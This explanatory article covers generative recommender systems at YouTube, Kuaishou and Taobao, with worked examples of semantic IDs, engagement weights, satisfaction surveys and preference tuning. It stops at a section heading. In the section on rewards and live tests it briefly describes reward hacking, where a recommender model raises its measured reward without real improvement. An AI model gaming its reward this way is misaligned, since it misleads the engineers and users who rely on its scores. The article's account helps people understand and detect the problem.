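# Aligning generative recommenders in deployed products with user intent, platform goals and content rules

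## What a generative recommender produces and whom it serves

A recommender system is software that chooses the few items to show each person, such as the next video in a feed or the products on a shop's front page, from a catalogue too large to browse. For most of their history, these systems used a model to score each candidate item and showed the items with the highest scores. A generative recommender instead writes its recommendation one token at a time, as a language model writes a sentence. A token is a small unit, such as a word fragment or a code. The tokens may spell out a video's identifier, a description of what the user seems to like, or an answer in ordinary prose. By the end of 2025, generative recommenders were live on YouTube, the Chinese video app Kuaishou and the shopping app Taobao.

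The dispute over whose wishes a recommendation list should follow is older than generative recommenders. The viewer, the company that earns money from the viewing, and whoever decides what may be shown can each want a different list.

### From the cascade to the generator

The older design, called a cascade, runs several models in sequence. A model that needs little compute retrieves a broad pool of candidates, a better one narrows the pool (pre-ranking), and a compute-heavy one ranks the remaining candidates. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (Zou and Sun, 2025) attributes this design to time pressure, because a method that recommends well but takes minutes is useless to a phone user. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), Kuaishou's system must answer more than 400,000 requests a second, each in under half a second.

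Ranking in stages is faster, but *OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that each stage limits how well the next can perform. If the faster model misses a video, the slower one can't rank it first.

A generative recommender "predicts item identifiers rather than scoring the full catalog" (*From Interests to Semantic IDs*, 2026). It can work within a multi-stage cascade, as at YouTube, where the generator supplies candidates to the retrieval stage and the later stages remain in place. It can also replace the whole cascade with a single model, as Kuaishou's OneRec does.

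For this to work, the identifiers must be something a model can sensibly generate, which traditional ones are not. *IDs That Mean Something* (Li, Salah and colleagues, 2026) gives "book #892" and "movie #4200" as examples. Such identifiers work for looking items up, but a model can't tell from the numbers that books 892 and 893 are on the same subject. What it learns about one item therefore doesn't transfer to others, and it knows nothing about a new item.

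*Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* (Rajput, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) addressed this problem with TIGER, the first system to generate semantic IDs for recommendation. A semantic ID is a short sequence of tokens for one item, built so that similar items share their first tokens. An item with the ID (10, 21, 35) should resemble (10, 21, 40) more than (10, 23, 32).

### A shop with four products

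Suppose a shop sells trail shoes, road shoes, a frying pan and a saucepan. A text encoder turns each product's description into an embedding, a list of numbers in which similar descriptions get similar values. Rajput and colleagues used 768 numbers per product, but one is enough for these four.

Two small codebooks then turn the embedding into tokens. The first holds the values 10 (token A) and 30 (token B), and the second holds −1 (token 1) and +1 (token 2). The procedure picks the value in the first codebook nearest to the embedding, subtracts it from the embedding, and picks the value in the second codebook nearest to the remainder.

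| Product | Embedding | First codebook | Remainder | Second codebook | Semantic ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail shoes | 9 | 10 (A) | −1 | −1 (1) | A1 |
| Road shoes | 11 | 10 (A) | +1 | +1 (2) | A2 |
| Frying pan | 29 | 30 (B) | −1 | −1 (1) | B1 |
| Saucepan | 31 | 30 (B) | +1 | +1 (2) | B2 |

The general rule, residual quantization, applies the same procedure to vectors. Starting with the embedding as r₀, step d finds the codebook entry e nearest to r_d, records its index as the token, and passes r_{d+1} = r_d − e to the next step. The first token captures the coarse category because the first step removes the largest part of the embedding. On a catalogue of Amazon beauty products, Rajput and colleagues found that one value of the first token covered most of the hair products, while another grouped make-up with skin care. If two items get the same tokens, an extra token at the end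 distinguishes them. A new pan that nobody has bought still gets an ID beginning with B, which gives the model some information about it.

Now training. A customer buys trail shoes, then a frying pan, then clicks on the saucepan. The history reads A 1 B 1 and the target is B 2. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training minimises

loss = −log P(B | A 1 B 1) − log P(2 | A 1 B 1 B).

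If the model gives the two correct tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the saucepan's probability is 0.42 and the loss is about 0.87. If training raises the token probabilities to 0.8 and 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.33. This is the same next-token training used to produce language models, with clicks in place of text.

To recommend products, the model generates item IDs from a customer's history, and a search procedure collects the most probable ones. Before that adjustment, the model would assign probabilities of 0.6 to B and 0.4 to A as the first token for a second customer with the same two purchases. Beam search keeps the best few partial sequences at every step, so with a width of two it keeps and extends both. If token 2 has probability 0.9 after A and 0.7 after B, the four complete IDs are B2 (0.42), A2 (0.36), B1 (0.18) and A1 (0.04). The search returns the top two, a lookup table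 converts them to products, and the customer sees the saucepan followed by the road shoes. A search that kept only the most probable token at each step would have returned only the saucepan.

Most possible IDs match no item in a real catalogue, so a model can generate an invalid one. In TIGER's experiments, each ID had four tokens from codebooks of 256, which gave about 4.3 billion combinations (the paper mistakenly has "trillion") for catalogues of 10,000 to 20,000 items. But only 0.1 to 1.6 percent of the top ten outputs were invalid, and a wider search can replace those. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of invalid IDs below 5 percent at YouTube, which has billions of videos.

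The shared tokens improve the model's predictions, as the TIGER paper showed by training the same kind of model on random codes of the same length. On sports products, the true next item appeared among the model's top five guesses 0.7 percent of the time with random codes and 2.6 percent with semantic IDs. Low figures are usual when a model must pick one item out of thousands. The best older method reached 2.5 percent, so the 2023 gain over existing recommenders was modest on that dataset, though it was larger on beauty products and toys. The approach appealed to large platforms because it might replace a patchwork of systems with a single language-style model, trained with what engineers already know about such models.

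### Identifiers, descriptions and prose

An identifier is the barest thing a recommender can generate. It names an item and gives no reason.

Taobao's system, described in the *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025), uses one language model to read a customer's history and write a profile of current interests. A second model turns the profile into tags, short phrases describing products the customer may be looking for. A retrieval model finds real products that match the tags, the existing ranking stages order them, and a third language model adds a one-sentence explanation. The customer never reads most of the generated text, but it determines which products appear.

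The descriptions can be quite personal. In an example from the *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026), the system files one customer under "K-pop Fandom" and records album pre-orders, concert attendance and a "strong focus on collection completeness". Another record first describes a frequent buyer of formula and nappies for a baby of up to six months. A later update changes the baby's age range to the next bracket and adds toddler toys.

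People can read and check text like this, but it identifies particular products poorly. The tag "rotating adjustable badminton racket stand" fits a wide variety of goods and contains none of the item-level evidence that retrieval relies on. The third version of RecGPT therefore generates semantic IDs alongside the words. In a live comparison with its predecessor, which used words alone, it raised product page views by 1.28 percent and the total value of sales by 3.97 percent. The new version also changed how the system remembers customers and how it reasons, so these gains cannot be attributed to the IDs alone.

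The third kind of output is prose addressed to the user, ranging from Taobao's one-line explanations to a chat assistant that discusses what to buy. Prose can go wrong in more ways than an identifier can. The catalogue lookup filters out an invalid ID, but a fluent sentence about a nonexistent product looks just like one about a real product. The remedy, which engineers call grounding, is to tie the generated words to real catalogue items or to events in the user's history.

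### What imitation leaves out

Next-token training teaches a model to continue sequences the way past sequences continued. This works fairly well for language but causes problems in recommendation, because an earlier recommender partly shaped the user histories the model learns from.

If the old system in the four-product shop never showed saucepans to people who had bought shoes, the logs contain no runner who clicked on a saucepan. A model trained on those logs will give saucepans a low probability after shoes, although runners may like saucepans as much as anyone does. The model reproduces the old system's choices about what to show, which it cannot distinguish from users' preferences. The *OneRec Technical Report* describes the same limit at Kuaishou, where the trained model fits the items that the previous system showed and so cannot exceed that system's performance limit. Taobao's engineers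 similarly complain that conventional recommenders "learn clicks from clicks". Semantic IDs reduce the problem by letting a model apply what it has learned about one B item to another, but they do not remove it.

*Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) observes that standard next-token training encodes neither graded feedback nor later usefulness. A customer who opens the road shoes, sees the price and leaves within two seconds produces the same training target as one who buys them and runs in them for a year. Clickbait exploits this gap, and systems that optimised for clicks rewarded catchy titles regardless of the content. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) counts clickbait among the earliest recognised cases of a misaligned recommender.

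For that reason, live products seldom train their recommenders to imitate all clicks equally. YouTube's engineers multiply the loss for each clicked video by a handcrafted reward or, to save computation, use the reward to decide which clicks enter the training set. This is sensible, but it means that the people who wrote the reward, rather than the training formula, determine which clicks count.

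### User, platform and rule-maker

Three parties have a stake in what a generative recommender produces. The user may want amusement, a cheap saucepan, or an hour that does not feel wasted afterwards. The platform wants revenue, and the attention and loyalty that bring it. Rule-makers set limits on what the system may recommend. They include legislators and regulators outside the company, and the staff inside it who write its content standards and sometimes work close to colleagues with sales targets.

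Users, the platform and rule-makers see different things. A user sees one list and knows how it felt. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, notes that users of AI assistants cannot verify that the system works in their interest because they have no access to the developer's training data, evaluations or monitoring. Users of a feed are no better placed. The platform sees every click, purchase and second of viewing, but not what the user wanted or may later regret. According to *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (2022), most recommenders optimise measures such as clicks, time spent or daily active users because these are easy to track and improve. Rule-makers inside the company work from user complaints, samples labelled by human reviewers, and classifiers trained on those labels. Those outside it depend largely on what the company publishes or must disclose by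 law.

Any two of these interests can conflict. In a shop, the user and the platform can disagree over price. A customer may need a basic saucepan when the shop would rather sell a copper one. Zou and Sun remark that the total value of sales suffers if transactions stay too small, even though cheap and appealing items may seem ideal to recommend. On social media, the conflict is over attention. *Recommender Systems and Algorithmic Hate* (2022) cites hateful posts, which draw many reactions although hardly anyone wants them at the top of a feed.

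Content rules can also conflict with what users want. Someone may sincerely want posts that advocate violence, click on them and rate them highly, but a content rule will still keep those posts out of the feed. Users can also lose posts that no rule was meant to catch. Stray and colleagues warn that classifiers for toxic language misread some remarks in ways biased by race and gender.

Kuaishou's generator beat the old system on several business measures, but without a separate filter it also showed markedly more material from content farms, which are accounts that mass-produce clipped and reposted videos. The company considered this bad for the platform and wanted to cap it, but had not built that limit into the generator.

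### Aligned with whom

Stray and colleagues define the recommender alignment problem as aligning recommendations with the goals of users, system designers and society as a whole. This definition lists the right parties to consider, but it is awkward as a target because their goals conflict, and even one user can have several. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes alignment with instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. For example, a customer who is trying to save money may ask a shop to show fewer shoes but keep clicking on them. The clicks are a revealed preference that conflicts with both the customer's instruction and their interest in saving money.

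Alignment is clearer when defined relative to a particular party. A generative recommender is aligned with a party to the extent that it behaves as that party intends. The phrase "an aligned feed" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies with whom the feed is aligned. A feed may be well aligned with its platform and poorly aligned with its users. When the parties intend incompatible things, no recommender can be fully aligned with all of them.

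*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) counts a system as misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense, such as the developer over the user or the user over society. People will disagree about what is disproportionate. The book adds that a system favouring its user at the developer's expense might count as value-aligned and still fail as a business. The platform builds the recommender and has an obvious reason not to build one like that. The intentions of users and outside rule-makers therefore shape the model only if the platform chooses to include them or someone compels it to.

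These interests sometimes coincide. Taobao's engineers report that RecGPT raised the variety of product categories that users clicked on by 6.96 percent and dwell time (how long a user stays on what the system shows) by 4.82 percent. They list both as benefits to users, and a 6.33 percent rise in the click rate as a benefit to merchants and the platform. More variety plausibly benefits users. Longer dwell time is a more doubtful benefit, because people linger over things they can't make sense of as well as things they enjoy, and the platform profits either way.

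### Rewards and live tests

To go beyond imitation, a platform needs to evaluate outputs that no user has seen. A feed can usually show only one list per request, so the logs don't record how the same person would have reacted to a different one. Engineers therefore train a reward model on recorded reactions to predict how good a proposed output is, where "good" means whatever they chose to have the model predict. The generator then produces many candidates, the reward model scores them, and the platform uses the scores to select what to show or as a signal for further training. When the score combines several objectives, the platform also sets the business weights, which determine how much a purchase counts relative to a like or a minute of viewing.

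A generator trained hard against such a score will learn to exploit its weak points. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to represent. If the four-product shop rewarded time spent on a product's page, its generator could score well by favouring the product with the most confusing description. This requires no intent to deceive, because training reinforces whatever scores well. Kuaishou's engineers suspected mild reward hacking when predicted viewing rose sharply but actual viewing in the app barely increased.

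They could notice the gap because they had run an A/B test, a live experiment that randomly assigns users to two versions of a product. With enough users, chance differences between the groups become small, so the remaining difference is the effect of the change. Zou and Sun consider these tests so central that their survey includes only papers with a live A/B result, 228 of them from 2020 to 2024. In its main trial of OneRec, Kuaishou gave the new system 5 percent of traffic for a week. At the company's scale, even a 0.1 percent change in time spent in the app counts as statistically significant.

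An experiment's comparison group matters as much as its number of users. When He and colleagues added their generator's candidates to YouTube's pool, they gave the best existing retrieval model the same number of extra places in the control group, so that a longer list of candidates could not explain the result. For short videos, the click rate on the recommendation panel rose by 4.96 percent and a satisfaction measure rose by 0.39 percent. For long videos, the increases were 0.76 and 0.06 percent. Random assignment makes it credible that the generator caused these changes. They are improvements only if the measures capture what users wanted, and a week-long trial like Kuaishou's cannot detect regret that begins after a month.

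## Before 2025: ranking by predicted engagement

The rewards that train generative recommenders come from a formula that feeds had used for years. For each candidate item, a model predicts how likely the user is to take each of several actions, such as watching most of a video, liking it or sharing it. The platform multiplies each prediction by a business weight and adds up the products:

score = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + … + wₖ × pₖ

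Each p is the predicted chance of one action, or a predicted amount of money or time, and each w is its weight. Items with higher scores appear higher in the feed. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes a weighted combination of this kind as the typical core of a modern recommender. Production formulas often have hundreds of additional terms and adjustments, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024).

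Suppose a feed can show a user a gossip clip, a guitar lesson or a sponsored clip. The table gives the model's predictions for each clip and the clip's score under three sets of weights. Each set lists the weights for long view, like and revenue, in that order.

| Clip | Long view | Like | Scaled revenue | Score with (1, 1, 0) | Score with (1, 3, 0) | Score with (1, 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
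| Gossip | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Guitar lesson | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Sponsored | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 1.03 |

The gossip clip ranks first under the first set of weights, the lesson under the second, and the sponsored clip under the third. The predictions are the same in all three cases, and only the platform's priorities change. With no weight on revenue, the lesson overtakes the gossip once a like counts for more than twice as much as a long view. If engineers use the score as a reward, a generator learns to output the identifier of the highest-scoring clip. Some later systems learn the weights instead of having them set by hand, but someone still has to choose what the learned weights should maximise.

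### The case for counting behaviour

Behavioural data are plentiful and cheap to collect because every view produces some, even when the viewer gives no opinion. Stray, Halevy and colleagues say that platforms have many orders of magnitude more behavioural data than data from surveys or paid raters.

Behaviour is also linked to retention, or whether people keep coming back. Cunningham and colleagues held a workshop with people from seven large platforms. Several of these platforms had run long experiments that gave some users a mostly chronological feed. Those users spent substantially less time on the platform and returned less often, and the gap lasted for months or years. In public experiments from 2020, a chronological feed reduced time spent by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram over three months.

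These comparisons are evidence for the full ranking formulas, but not necessarily for ranking by engagement alone, because the formulas also included measures of quality, such as scores for spam or clickbait. Chronological order is also a weak baseline; on Facebook, it raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by 70 percent.

The experiments also do not show which weights are best. Each set of weights needs its own large, long trial, and estimates from ordinary logs mix the effect of a post with differences between the people who saw it. Short trials can even make the worse feed look better. When Facebook removed some quality terms for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month and lower after two years. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time fell by 0.5 percent in the first three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and passed that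 of the comparison group.

### Facebook's points for reactions

In late 2017, Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less than before, according to CNN Business' *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. The company responded by changing its ranking weights. Adam Mosseri, who then ran the News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that the feed would give priority to posts that sparked conversations and meaningful interactions between people.

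Internal documents that reached the press in 2021 show that a like was worth 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text 5, and a reply to an event invitation 15, according to a CNN report carried by the broadcaster KEYT. The company set these weights using experiments that gave some posts a few more likes and others a few more comments. Staff used the results to predict how many more original posts each kind of feedback would lead people to write. The weights therefore reflected what kept people posting, which matters to a company with falling activity but isn't obviously what a reader wants from a feed.

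Facebook gave an emoji five points because it took an extra step and signalled a stronger emotional impression than a like, Nieman Lab (2021) reports. The angry emoji initially earned the same five points as the others, and one employee warned that this could favour controversial posts over agreeable ones. By 2019 the company's data scientists had found that posts with many angry emojis were more likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. Facebook cut the angry emoji's weight to four in 2018 and eventually to zero.

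The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that internal Facebook research found publishers and political parties were shifting their posts toward outrage and sensationalism because these drew comments and reactions. An ordinary A/B test is poorly suited to detecting this shift. It changes the ranking for only some readers, but publishers write the same posts for everyone, so both groups see the angrier posts.

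The evidence on how the change affected readers is more mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 test in which the new weights raised the number of users reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5 percent. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users who had the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. The documents contain stronger evidence that the change damaged political and news content than that it made the average user unhappy.

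### Users who watch more than they want to

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that such failures would remain even if a platform cared only about its users' welfare and not about profit. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, without knowing whether the guest wanted more or hoped someone would take the bowl away.

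In their model, the user has an impulsive self, "system 1", and a forward-looking self, "system 2", and only system 2's preferences count as the user's real ones.

1. The user sees one item after another. While system 2 remains interested, an item is worth v on average. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
2. After each item, system 2 stays interested with probability q, which the paper calls the span of the content. Once system 2 loses interest, further items bring it no value but still cost W.
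3. With probability p, an item hooks system 1, and the user moves on to the next item without deliberating. The paper calls p moreishness. If the item doesn't hook system 1, system 2 decides whether to leave.
4. A session therefore has a wanted part, which averages 1/(1 − q) items, and an unwanted part, which averages p/(1 − p) items.
5. System 2 foresees all this and stays away if it expects a net loss.

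Adding up the two parts gives the quantities that matter:

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The platform observes only the length of the session. Suppose v is 3 and W is 1.

| Feed | Moreishness p | Span q | Items per session | Utility to system 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 4 |
| Content that interests for longer | 0 | 0.75 | 4 | 8 |
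| More moreish content | 0.67 | 0.50 | 4 | 2 |
| Still more moreish | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 0 |
| Beyond that | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 (user stays away) |

The second and third feeds both double the session from two items to four, so an A/B test of session length would show the same gain for each, even though one doubles the user's utility and the other halves it. If the platform keeps making its content more moreish, sessions lengthen until the user suddenly quits. The paper uses this to explain why some of the heaviest users go "cold turkey".

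If the content that hooks people is also more enjoyable, some moreishness raises utility, and only the pursuit of ever longer sessions cancels the gain. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the best for the user, it must either be more moreish than the best content or have a longer span and a lower value, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces one short one. They also prove that maximising engagement is nearly harmless when no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value.

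The model weakens the argument from retention. In the fourth row of the table, the user still visits the platform but gets no net benefit. Continued use shows that people expect to be no worse off with the platform than without it, but a different feed could still be much better for them.

There are two reasons for caution. The paper treats what people prefer on reflection as what they really want, but people can also be wrong on reflection. Someone who claims to prefer documentaries may simply enjoy gossip. The model is also purely theoretical and assumes that users don't change or form habits, so it gives no estimate of how moreish any real feed is. To find out, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform could check whether longer sessions go with better survey answers, or suggest breaks and see whether people leave.

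### What Twitter's ranking amplified

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether Twitter's ranking algorithm showed people what they said they wanted. In April 2023, the algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten types of engagement, including retweets, replies and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

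The study ran in February 2023 with 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each participant's personalised timeline and hid them from view. The researchers also retrieved the ten newest tweets from the accounts the participant followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. For political tweets, they also rated the slant, any hostility to the side they opposed (their out-group), and how the tweet made them feel about each side.

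The table shows the average difference between the engagement-based and chronological timelines, in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how much ratings varied within the chronological timeline.

| What participants reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Tweet is partisan | +0.24 |
| Tweet expresses hostility to the reader's out-group or in-group | +0.24 |
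| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |
| Reader feels better about the out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Among political tweets alone, the difference in expressed anger was 0.75. The algorithm selected angrier political tweets than participants got from the accounts they followed, and participants said they wanted the algorithm's selection less. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the same kind of ranking increased time spent. For political tweets, then, what held people's attention differed from what they said they wanted. Across all topics, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so the audit does not show that chronological feeds are better in general.

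Milli and colleagues also built an alternative timeline from each participant's roughly twenty tweets, scoring each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and keeping the top ten. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this selection contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness and less partisanship. The drop in partisanship came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the opposing side stayed about the same.

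Using hostility to break ties between equally wanted tweets sharply reduced hostile content without increasing tweets from the reader's own side. With only twenty tweets to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, the experiment can't show what a platform could do with its full catalogue. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and the study didn't measure lasting effects. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram that lasted up to three months found no significant effect of the ranking on political polarisation.

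### From human values to another term in the score

A recommender that follows users' stated wishes perfectly may still harm society if those wishes can leave hostility towards other people untouched. In their 2022 synthesis, Stray and colleagues set the broader aim of enacting the values of the individuals and societies a recommender serves. They define values as what people "consider important in life", and include the values of creators and people who don't use the product.

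They compiled a list of values by combining earlier lists, adding some values of their own, and consulting about 40 people from universities, companies, the media and civil society. The list includes usefulness, well-being, control, privacy, free expression and safety. They don't claim that these values are compatible. One user's free expression can make other users feel unsafe. If a system infers that someone has an eating disorder, respecting their control over the feed favours showing the dieting videos they ask for, while protecting their well-being favours withholding those videos.

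In the programme's engineering example, a news service wants its readers to understand several political perspectives. The team first studies how such attempts have backfired, since some people react to opposing views by rejecting them. Human raters then judge whether sets of articles contain constructive contributions from several sides, and the team trains a model to predict their judgements. The team adds that prediction to the ranking, runs an A/B test, and negotiates with colleagues if engagement falls. It also limits how far later product changes may reduce diversity. In 2021, Stray and colleagues had used the term "values engineering" for the central step, training classifiers on examples that people have labelled for some value.

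In the three-clip example, a value enters the feed as one more predicted quantity with its own weight. Existing systems can use values this way, but the approach keeps the weaknesses of the score, including the risk of reward hacking. A measure may also work less well for some people than for others. If older people read more slowly, time spent on an article will overstate their satisfaction. The company still negotiates the size of the weight internally, although the 2022 synthesis suggests involving outsiders, for example through panels of users.

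### Asking users, and predicting their answers

The most direct way to learn whether people are satisfied is to ask them. A platform shows a short question to a random sample of viewers, trains a model to predict the answers from behaviour and other data, and applies the model to everyone else. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop used surveys about individual items in this way. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predictions of whether users would call a post "worth your time" to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent.

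Few users answer satisfaction questionnaires. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou shows a questionnaire on about 0.5 percent of video views and that fewer than 2 percent of those questionnaires get a response, which is less than one answer per 10,000 views. Predictions from such sparse data can be poor. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions accounted for roughly 4 percent of the variation in answers.

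People who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) used a model to estimate satisfaction in almost 8,900 customer-service chats, most of which had no survey response. The average estimate was 3.62 for customers who had returned a survey and 2.91 for the rest. These scores are predictions, and they come from service chats rather than video feeds, but the gap is large enough to make raw survey averages suspect.

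Platforms can correct for some of the differences between users who answer survey questions and those who don't. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, estimated how likely each user was to respond, based on traits such as age, region and activity, and gave more weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom respond. The method can't correct for differences missing from the platform's records, such as a bad mood that makes people ignore the question.

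The timing of a survey also affects which videos it covers. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, so that the answer is based on real viewing. It therefore never asks about videos that people rejected at once. Bakhshi and colleagues triggered their surveys at random, including after skipped videos.

Survey answers also depend on the wording. Workshop participants found that people gave different answers when asked whether they liked a post and whether it was good for the world. Most people choose 4 or 5 on five-point scales, so YouTube has offered mostly superlatives, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

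A survey question can also favour one party's goals over another's. Bakhshi and colleagues compared almost 200,000 answers to three questions: whether a video matched the user's interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Answers to the last question best predicted whether people came back the next day, which makes that question attractive to a platform. But someone who regularly spends evenings watching gossip clips could truthfully answer "very likely" even if their reflective self, in Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, would rather not return.

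Some engineers infer users' intentions from behaviour rather than surveys. Stanford's *Behavioral insights enhance AI-driven recommendations* describes a YouTube system that predicts whether a visitor wants new or familiar creators, then uses that prediction to fill the home page. The system raised daily active users by 0.05 percent, which the researchers call one of the larger recent gains in the platform's metrics. Because it infers intentions from behaviour, it has no independent check on whether people regret what they watch.

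### Survey models in live video feeds

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a large deployment of a model that predicts survey answers. Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers of Reels, its short-video feed, to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. Engineers reduce the answers to two classes and train a small model on them. The model's inputs are the main ranking system's predictions and features of the user and the video, and its output becomes another input to the final score. Meta also uses the model earlier in the pipeline to find candidate videos.

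Suppose the model gives the gossip clip from the earlier example a 0.20 chance of matching the user's interests and the guitar lesson a 0.80 chance. With weights of (1, 1, 0) for the other terms and 0.1 for the interest match, the gossip clip still ranks first, with a score of 0.77 to the lesson's 0.73. At a weight of 0.5, the lesson ranks first, with 1.05 to 0.85. The order changes at a weight of about 0.17, so what users say they like affects the ranking here only if the platform gives it more weight than that. Meta describes its own adjustment for videos with a high predicted match as a "modest boost".

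In offline tests, the model's precision was 63.2 percent, compared with 48.3 percent for the company's earlier rules of thumb, so more than a third of the videos it identified as matches were wrong. In an A/B test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent and low ones fell by 6.84 percent. Total engagement rose by 5.2 percent, and violations of content rules fell by 0.34 percent. The survey gains are somewhat less impressive than they look, because the company trained the model to predict the same kind of answers it used to judge success. The rise in engagement doesn't have that problem, but engagement is the measure the surveys were meant to correct. Meta lists bias in survey sampling and users with little history among the remaining problems.

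Kuaishou's ranking model continuously takes in new survey answers. Behavioural data would swamp these answers in ordinary training, so Li and colleagues gave the surveys a small, separate set of parameters that training on clicks and watch time can't change. The main model can use what these parameters have learned, and an additional training step nudges its ranking towards videos that people called satisfying.

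The company ran a seven-day A/B test in two parts of its service. The measure of satisfied survey answers rose by 0.93 and 0.53 percent, and the measure of dissatisfied answers fell by 0.65 and 1.13 percent. Watch time rose by about half a percent in both. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), which uses questionnaire data from the same project to measure bias in behavioural signals, treats the answers as only an approximation of satisfaction because true satisfaction usually can't be observed.

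In both companies' trials, survey answers and engagement improved together, so neither company had to decide how much viewing time to give up for more satisfied users.

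## February 2025: preference tuning in a live video feed

The survey models at Facebook and Kuaishou changed the scores of individual videos, and a ranking stage then put the videos in order. In February 2025, Deng and colleagues at Kuaishou described OneRec, a feed in which one model generates the whole list, with no separate ranking stage. *GR-LLMs* (2025), a review of such systems, calls OneRec the first end-to-end recommender in industrial use. Without a ranking formula to adjust, Kuaishou had to build its idea of a good recommendation into the model's training. It borrowed Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) from chatbot training. DPO trains a model on pairs of outputs, one better and one worse.

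### Learning from "high-quality" sessions

A session is the batch of 5 to 10 short videos that the app returns for one request. OneRec's generator takes as input 256 videos the user has watched or reacted to, and outputs semantic IDs for five new ones, each three tokens long. It can take the first four videos into account when it generates the fifth, while generators that predict one item at a time need handwritten rules to turn their predictions into a varied list.

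The generator first learns to imitate sessions that Kuaishou classes as high-quality, using the standard next-token loss. The criteria include watching at least five of the videos, spending more than a set time on the session, and liking, saving or sharing a video.

Under these criteria, heavier use counts as a better session. Someone who wanted a recipe, found it in the second video and closed the app may have been satisfied, but watched too few videos for the session to qualify. The session would easily have qualified if they had watched all ten videos, even if they wished they had stopped after two. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the first two criteria can't distinguish valuable content from moreish content. Likes and shares are better evidence of approval, but they favour the tastes of people who react a lot. None of the listed criteria counts a complaint against a session.

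### Why a feed has no preference pairs

To train a chatbot on human preferences, developers have a language model write two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. Earlier methods fitted a reward model to many such judgements, then used reinforcement learning to raise the chatbot's reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, introduced DPO, which is simpler and takes less computation because it trains the chatbot directly on the pairs.

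A video feed doesn't produce such pairs, because it shows one list per request and the user never compares two.

Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, avoided this by treating an item the user had chosen as preferred and randomly drawn items as rejected. This needs no human labelling, but the user may never have seen the "rejected" items. Random items are also often so unsuitable that a trained model learns little from avoiding them.

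Deng and colleagues instead had a reward model do the comparing. Their procedure, which they call iterative preference alignment, works as follows:

1. Engineers train a reward model on logged sessions to predict four outcomes: session watch time, views, follows and likes. The model considers the videos in a session together, so it can take their combination into account.
2. For a random 1 percent of training samples, the current generator writes 128 candidate sessions, using beam search.
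3. The reward model scores all 128.
4. The session with the highest score becomes the preferred output and the one with the lowest score the rejected output.
5. Training updates the generator with the DPO loss on that pair, added to the next-token loss. The other 99 percent of samples use the next-token loss alone.
6. The updated generator writes the candidates for the next round.

The lowest-scoring candidate is still among the generator's 128 most probable sessions, so it is a mistake the generator might make and is more instructive than a random list. Producing candidates for 5 percent of samples would have taken five times as much computing power as for 1 percent, which already achieved about 95 percent of the best result.

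The paper doesn't explain how the four predictions are combined into one score, so outsiders can't tell which business weights determine which session the generator is trained to prefer.

### The DPO loss, with one pair worked out

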